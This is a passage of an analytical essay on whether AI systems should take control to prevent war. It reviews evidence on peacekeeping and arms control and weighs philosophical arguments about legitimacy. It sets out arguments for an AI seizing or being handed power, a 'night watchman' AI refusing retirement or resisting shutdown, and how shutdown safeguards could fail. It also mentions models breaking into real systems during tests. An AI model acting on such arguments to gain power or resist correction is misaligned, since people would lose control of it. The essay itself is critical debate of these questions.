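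After 1989, peacekeepers cut the risk of another war by 68 per cent. If 40 per cent of ceasefires would otherwise have collapsed within five years, this reduction would lower the share to about 15 per cent. But the estimate comes from only 51 periods of peace, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4 per cent to 89 per cent. For the whole period since 1947, the reduction was 32 per cent, which could easily be due to chance.

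The type of mission seems to matter. The table gives the change in the risk of another war that Fortna found for each type.

| Type of mission | What it does | Since 1947 | Since 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Monitors a ceasefire and reports violations | −80% | −81% |
| Traditional | Places lightly armed troops between the sides | −54% | −86% |
| Multidimensional | Also helps with elections, policing and reform | −28% | −53% |
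| Enforcement | May use force without the sides' consent | +88% | −43% |

Missions that the warring sides had agreed to did better than those that could impose peace by force. Enforcement missions may have done worse because they had the hardest cases. Most of these estimates are also too imprecise to trust individually. Still, the pattern does not support the idea that more force always brings more peace.

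The number of troops matters too. In *UN Peacekeeping and Violence in Civil Wars*, Hultman, Kathman and Shannon describe their study of battle deaths in African civil wars from 1992 to 2011. Fighting between a government and one rebel group killed almost 22 people a month on average when there were no UN troops, and about six when there were 10,000. Such fighting typically lasts 72 months, so 10,000 troops who stayed throughout would prevent about 1,150 deaths in the fighting with each rebel group. UN police and observers had no similar effect on battle deaths. In *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War* (2013), the same researchers had argued that large numbers of troops and police also protect civilians. Matthew Kocher published a critical re-analysis of that work in 2014, and the researchers replied the next year.

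None of these studies is an experiment, and if the UN tends to send large forces once the worst fighting is over, deaths would have fallen anyway. Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020), in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, acknowledge well-known problems with the research but think that, because so many studies have similar findings, scholars should now ask how and when peacekeeping works. Di Salvatore and Ruggeri add that researchers had not compared peacekeeping's short-term and long-term effects on the host country's politics and economy.

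Hegre, Hultman and Nygård (2018), in *U.N. Peacekeeping Really Can Be Effective. Here's How We Tabulated This*, fitted a statistical model to conflicts from 1960 to 2013 and used it to simulate the years from 2001 under different UN peacekeeping policies. They estimate that with no peacekeeping, three or four more countries would have been in major conflict in 2013. With well-funded missions and strong mandates in most conflicts, there would have been two or three major conflicts that year instead of six. Their journal article, *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations* (2019), estimates that this more ambitious policy would have cost 200 billion dollars over 13 years and saved 150,000 lives, compared with no peacekeeping. That is about 1.3 million dollars per life, counting only deaths in battle.

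The six conflicts included those in Syria and Afghanistan. Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to protect Syria's government, and the United States was fighting in Afghanistan. The simulation therefore estimates what peacekeeping could do if the great powers allowed it.

### Mediation and arms control

Mediation has a more mixed record. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) compared three styles of mediation in international crises from 1918 to 2001: helping the sides communicate, proposing terms, and using rewards and threats to push them towards a deal. Rewards and threats did most to produce a formal agreement and end the crisis, but helping the sides communicate did most to reduce tension afterwards.

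*Agreement without Peace?* (Beardsley 2008) offers an explanation for why peace agreements brokered by a powerful mediator can fail. The mediator gives the sides artificial reasons to settle. As its influence fades and their demands change, the agreement can prove less durable than one they would have reached alone. A permanent AI enforcer might avoid this problem because its influence would never fade, but the peace might then depend on the enforcer, and removing it would become more dangerous the longer it stayed.

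Nobody can estimate the effect of arms control in the same way, because the world has no comparison group. Some of its direct results are clear. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and inspected each other's work. By 2023, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is probably part of the reason, along with alliances that protect states without nuclear weapons.

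Treaties can also fail badly. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining a treaty that banned such weapons but had no inspections. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons.

### Failures since 2022

Governments have been cutting back on these tools as war deaths have risen. Pfeifer Cruz and van der Lijn (2026), in *Developments and Trends in Multilateral Peace Operations, 2025*, count 78,633 people serving in peace operations at the end of 2025, 49 per cent fewer than in 2016 and the fewest since at least 2000. Major donors paid late or not at all, which left UN peacekeeping $2 billion short on a $5.6 billion budget. A mission to help Haiti's police fight gangs had a planned strength of 2,500 but only 737 uniformed personnel when it closed.

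The Security Council has not set up a new UN-led peacekeeping operation since 2014, according to SIPRI's *Peacekeeping in peril amid plummeting troop numbers and geopolitical deadlock* (2026). After American pressure to end the mission in Lebanon, the Council renewed it for the last time, until 31 December 2026. Global Issues' *UN peace operations work to create, preserve peace* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the General Assembly in August 2026 that peace operations must adapt. Countries increasingly send peace operations to contain violence where there is no peace agreement to carry out.

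Mediators have had little success with the deadliest wars. Badanjak, Amaya-Panche and colleagues found in *Peace Agreements in 2024* that most agreement-making that year was in Colombia, while the wars in Ukraine and Gaza produced no formal, published agreements. PeaceRep, a research programme that tracks peace agreements, recorded 63 new ones in 2025 and says agreements are becoming fewer and more fragmented. In February 2026 the White House claimed that President Trump had ended eight conflicts. Wise and Farquhar checked this claim against PeaceRep's data in *Ending wars or making deals?* and concluded that American mediation had resolved none of the eight.

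Arms control has also weakened. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, three years before the treaty expired, and left a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines because they fear a Russian invasion.

In *Is world peace even possible?* (2026), Alex Bellamy, who studies the prevention of atrocities, argues that war is a human choice, that researchers know a good deal about what prevents it, and that governments should rebuild the tools that work. A supporter of control by AI can reply that governments' refusal to do so is the reason AI should take control. Knowing that peacekeeping works is little help if governments won't spend 17 billion dollars a year on it, about 0.6 per cent of what the world spent on its armed forces in 2024.

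But the same governments would have to agree to the handover. A state that won't give up its veto over a mission in Lebanon is unlikely to let a machine disable its missiles. The best answer is that a handover needs agreement only once, whereas peacekeeping needs money and votes every year. A severe scare might produce that agreement, but it might also produce a treaty or a reformed Security Council, which people could correct later if it turned out badly.

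### AI that helps without ruling

AI systems can also improve the human tools without holding authority over anyone. VIEWS, a forecasting project run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, uses machine learning to predict deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. It publishes monthly forecasts for countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, for squares of land about 55 kilometres across.

Much of the accuracy of such forecasts comes from the tendency of violent places to stay violent. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh use the term "hard problem" for predicting war in a country that has been peaceful. Suppose 100 countries are at peace and two will be at war within a year. If a system catches 80 per cent of new wars and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other countries, only about one in seven of its alarms will be correct. The alarms could still be useful, since sending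 a diplomat costs far less than a war. But nobody has shown that forecasting prevents wars, and governments can ignore a good warning, as they did at El Fasher.

The "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is an AI mediator that Google DeepMind tested on more than 5,000 people in Britain. Small groups gave their views on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted statements that everyone might accept, predicted how each person would rank them, and revised the top-ranked one in response to the group's criticism. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2024 that participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and that agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points on average.

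That result is encouraging for citizens' assemblies, but peace talks are much harder. The study's participants had no armies, no dead relatives to avenge and no reason to lie about what they would accept. They also lost nothing if the others broke the agreement. An AI that drafts better compromises does not make enemies trust each other, though it might help them find a deal that both would want to keep.

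Treaty verification has the clearest technical results. A worldwide network of sensors monitors for nuclear tests that would violate the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In 2010, Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and colleagues reported that their AI program missed about half as many seismic events as the automatic system then in use, and found some that human analysts had missed. Better detection makes cheating riskier, but it can't make a government join. The treaty has never come into force because several states, including the United States, have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

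These systems have not shown that they can prevent a major war, and they do nothing about governments that refuse to act. But they show that some benefits people expect from a superhuman ruler, such as better foresight and impartial drafting, do not require putting a machine in control.

### Can the need for peace create a right to rule?

Even if human tools for reducing violence failed completely and an AI system would keep the peace, someone would still have to explain why it should be in charge. The philosopher David Estlund asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon may know better than a patient what the patient needs, but still can't operate on a competent adult who refuses.

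Hobbes gave the classic argument that the need for peace can create authority. In *Leviathan*, each person agrees with every other to give up the right to govern himself and to authorise a sovereign to act for them all. The sovereign makes no promise in return, so it cannot break the agreement, and its subjects may not depose it. They owe it obedience as long as it can protect them. Hobbes also thought consent given out of fear was binding, so people who submitted to a conqueror to save their lives were as bound as those who had chosen a king. On that view, an AI system could seize power first and obtain valid consent afterwards.

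Hobbes went further when he wrote about God, whose right to rule he derived from irresistible power. Human rulers lack such power, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest by stealth or with help from others. A superintelligence might have it. Hobbes's reasoning might therefore imply that the machine had a right to rule because nobody could resist it, which is a good reason to doubt the reasoning. John Locke compared submitting to an absolute ruler for protection from other people to avoiding polecats and foxes but being eaten by lions, because the ruler could do people more harm than they could do one another.

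In a 1784 essay, Immanuel Kant says that people need a master to make them obey the law, but that any master they find will be human and will need a master too. A supporter of AI control can argue that a machine without human selfishness would solve this problem, but it would do so only if people could trust the machine without a master over it.

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant rejects a universal monarchy even though he wants to end war. He argues that laws lose their force as a government grows larger, and that a single world power would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He prefers a voluntary federation of free states. An AI system might overcome the problem of size, because it could govern distant places as easily as near ones. But that would make Kant's warning more serious, since a despotism that governed the world efficiently might never collapse.

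People under an all-powerful AI would be unfree by the standard of Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997), even if the AI never harmed anyone. The book defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another by having the power to interfere in their choices at will, even if that power is never used. A slave whose master lets him do as he likes is still a slave, because he depends on the master's continuing goodwill.

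People are not dominated by interference they control. Ulysses told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas, so they did not dominate him when they kept him there. An AI enforcer might likewise leave people free if they set its task and could change it. Critics such as Thomas Simpson reply that Pettit's standard is impossible to meet, because a large enough group of citizens could always overpower anyone. This is a strong objection to treating domination as all or nothing, but depending on millions of people who would have to act together is still very different from depending on a single system that could act alone.

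### Judging rulers by their decisions

The opposing view is that political power is a means to an end, so whoever would decide best should decide. Bentham's Bulldog uses this view to answer the objection that handing control to AI would disenfranchise people. The argument is that voters already leave most decisions to representatives, children can't vote, and nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer must help choose which treatments scientists develop. On this view, giving people a veto over a wiser AI would be like letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

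The essay also argues that human rule might disenfranchise far more beings than AI rule would. If future computers contain conscious minds, these could vastly outnumber people, and a human government might ignore their interests. The essay suggests a compromise in which people would keep control of the solar system and AI systems would decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Someone who thinks such minds are likely and that their numbers matter should take this argument seriously, but it has little to do with stopping people from killing one another.

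The comparisons with existing practice are weaker because none of them involves permanent authority that nobody can challenge. Voters can remove their representatives. Children grow up, and until then the adults who decide for them must answer to the law. Patients can refuse the cancer drugs that scientists choose to study. The chess comparison has a different problem, which is that chess players agree on what winning means, whereas people argue about politics partly because they want different things. These examples do support giving experts a great deal of influence.

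Even someone who cares only about results has reasons to keep rulers accountable. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine, because governments that can lose elections have a strong reason to prevent one. Rulers whom nobody could remove were responsible for most of the largest mass killings. A defender of the instrumental view can answer that this evidence is about human rulers, but people might also need to remove an AI that had good goals but was mistaken.

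So the instrumental view supports a handover only if people can tell that the machine's decisions would be better and would stay better. On Pettit's view, people would lose something important even then. We can't use violence statistics to decide how much that loss matters compared with millions of lives, because that is a moral question. Most people would probably accept some domination if it were the only way to prevent a nuclear war.

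### Handover and seizure

An emergency can justify acting without consent. If a bus driver faints, a passenger may grab the wheel without asking the other passengers, but only to stop the bus, not to keep driving it afterward. Similarly, an AI system might be justified in preventing an imminent nuclear launch. That would not justify keeping control of the missiles once the danger had passed, let alone taking over the courts and the economy.

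A legitimate handover would therefore need people to agree to it, limit it and be able to reverse it. People are supposed to submit humbly to Huer's judge and executioner, which is the closest it comes to meeting any of these conditions. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* comes much closer, because Neyman wants the major powers to agree on a narrow list of duties and keep the ability to change it.

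It is still unclear whose agreement counts. Neyman asks readers to imagine a treaty from 1700 in which England gave the other major powers parts of Canada in exchange for the whole galaxy outside the Earth. He says this treaty should have no force today, because the powers of 1700 did not speak for everyone then or since and did not understand what they were giving away. The same objection applies to a night watchman, because a few governments, some of them dictatorships, would be accepting a world enforcer on behalf of billions of people, and nobody could fully understand what a superintelligence would do in that role.

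This does not make every such treaty illegitimate, since governments often make lasting commitments for people who never voted on them. But later generations can usually withdraw from a treaty, and the harder it is to withdraw, the more the treaty's legitimacy depends on the original consent.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts part of this point. The essay says that an early handover should ideally include a legal process for people to take back control, like a constitutional convention. It also rightly notes that human rule can lock in bad institutions for a very long time. But people have overthrown or outlived many of them, partly because the rulers who defended them were mortal and depended on others to obey.

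### Could a night watchman be made to retire?

Under Neyman's rules, the major powers could agree by consensus to amend the night watchman's duties or retire it. Consensus is hard to reach even when most governments want a change. If five powers each had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of one another, all five would agree about a third of the time. With ten powers, the chance falls to 11 per cent. The UN Charter is similarly hard to amend, because any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can block a change. Members have amended it only three times, and never to remove the veto.

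A time limit would help with this part of the problem. If the night watchman's authority expired every ten years unless the powers renewed it, disagreement would end its rule instead of prolonging it. But one state could then bring back the danger of war by refusing to renew it, perhaps because it was planning an invasion.

The deeper worry is that no one could make the AI give up control. When a president loses an election and refuses to leave, soldiers, judges and officials can stop obeying, but a machine that can stop every army does not depend on their obedience. A commenter on Neyman's proposal asks, "But who night-watches the night-watchman?" An aligned system will retire when the rules tell it to, but the retirement rule will be useless if the system is misaligned, which is when people need it most.

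Neyman wants the night watchman to resist any shutdown outside the agreed procedure, so even a well-meaning system would have to judge whether the procedure had been followed. If the powers voted to retire it but it suspected that one had voted under threat, it might refuse to step down because it believed the vote was invalid. Neyman suggests that a panel of people or AI systems could settle such questions, or that the night watchman could predict the panel's decision. A real panel would be safer, because a prediction leaves the final judgement with the machine.

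People could try to keep physical control of the system instead. For example, ten governments could each supply part of its electricity, chips and weapons, so that any seven of them could shut it down by withdrawing their share. The system could then resist one aggressor, or even three, but would still depend on the rest. It could not stop an attack by seven governments acting together, so people would give up some protection against war to keep the ability to shut the system down. This arrangement would also conflict with Neyman's suggestions that the system improve itself and perhaps earn its own resources in the world economy, since both would make it less dependent on the governments meant to restrain it.

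Retiring the AI system would be dangerous even if it complied. After fifty years of enforced peace, states might have no working deterrents, alliances or habits of negotiation. Each would have reason to rearm before the others did. A legal right to take back control would be much less useful if nobody dared to use it, so people would have to maintain their own institutions for preventing war while the system was in charge.

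### What developers tell their models

AI developers currently tell their models not to take power, even for good ends. Anthropic's constitution, a January 2026 document on how its Claude models should think and behave, says they should avoid "seeking to gain or maintain power in unauthorized ways". It also says Claude should not go rogue, meaning act on its own in ways that people cannot correct, "even in scenarios where going rogue would be ethical and good". Anthropic accepts the possible drawbacks because people can't yet verify an AI system's motives and reasoning well enough to allow exceptions.

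A strict rule against seizing power might be better than case-by-case judgement. Suppose seizing power would be justified in one situation out of 1,000. If a model always recognised that case but also wrongly saw a justification in 1 per cent of the others, about ten of every eleven seizures would be mistakes. A wiser model would make fewer errors, but people would still need a way to check that it was wise enough.

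The constitution also covers people who might use AI to seize power. Past tyrants needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and AI could remove that check by doing those people's work. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to act as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, likewise tells models not to pursue goals of their own, such as gathering resources or avoiding shutdown, and not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality.

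These rules forbid AI from seizing control, but they allow some handovers. Anthropic expects to give AI systems more autonomy as trust grows, but urges extreme caution about granting them power that nobody can take back. The companies can also rewrite the rules, and models may disobey them, as Claude models did when they broke into real systems during security tests. A model that followed the rules could advise governments to hand over control of their weapons, but it would have to let the governments decide.
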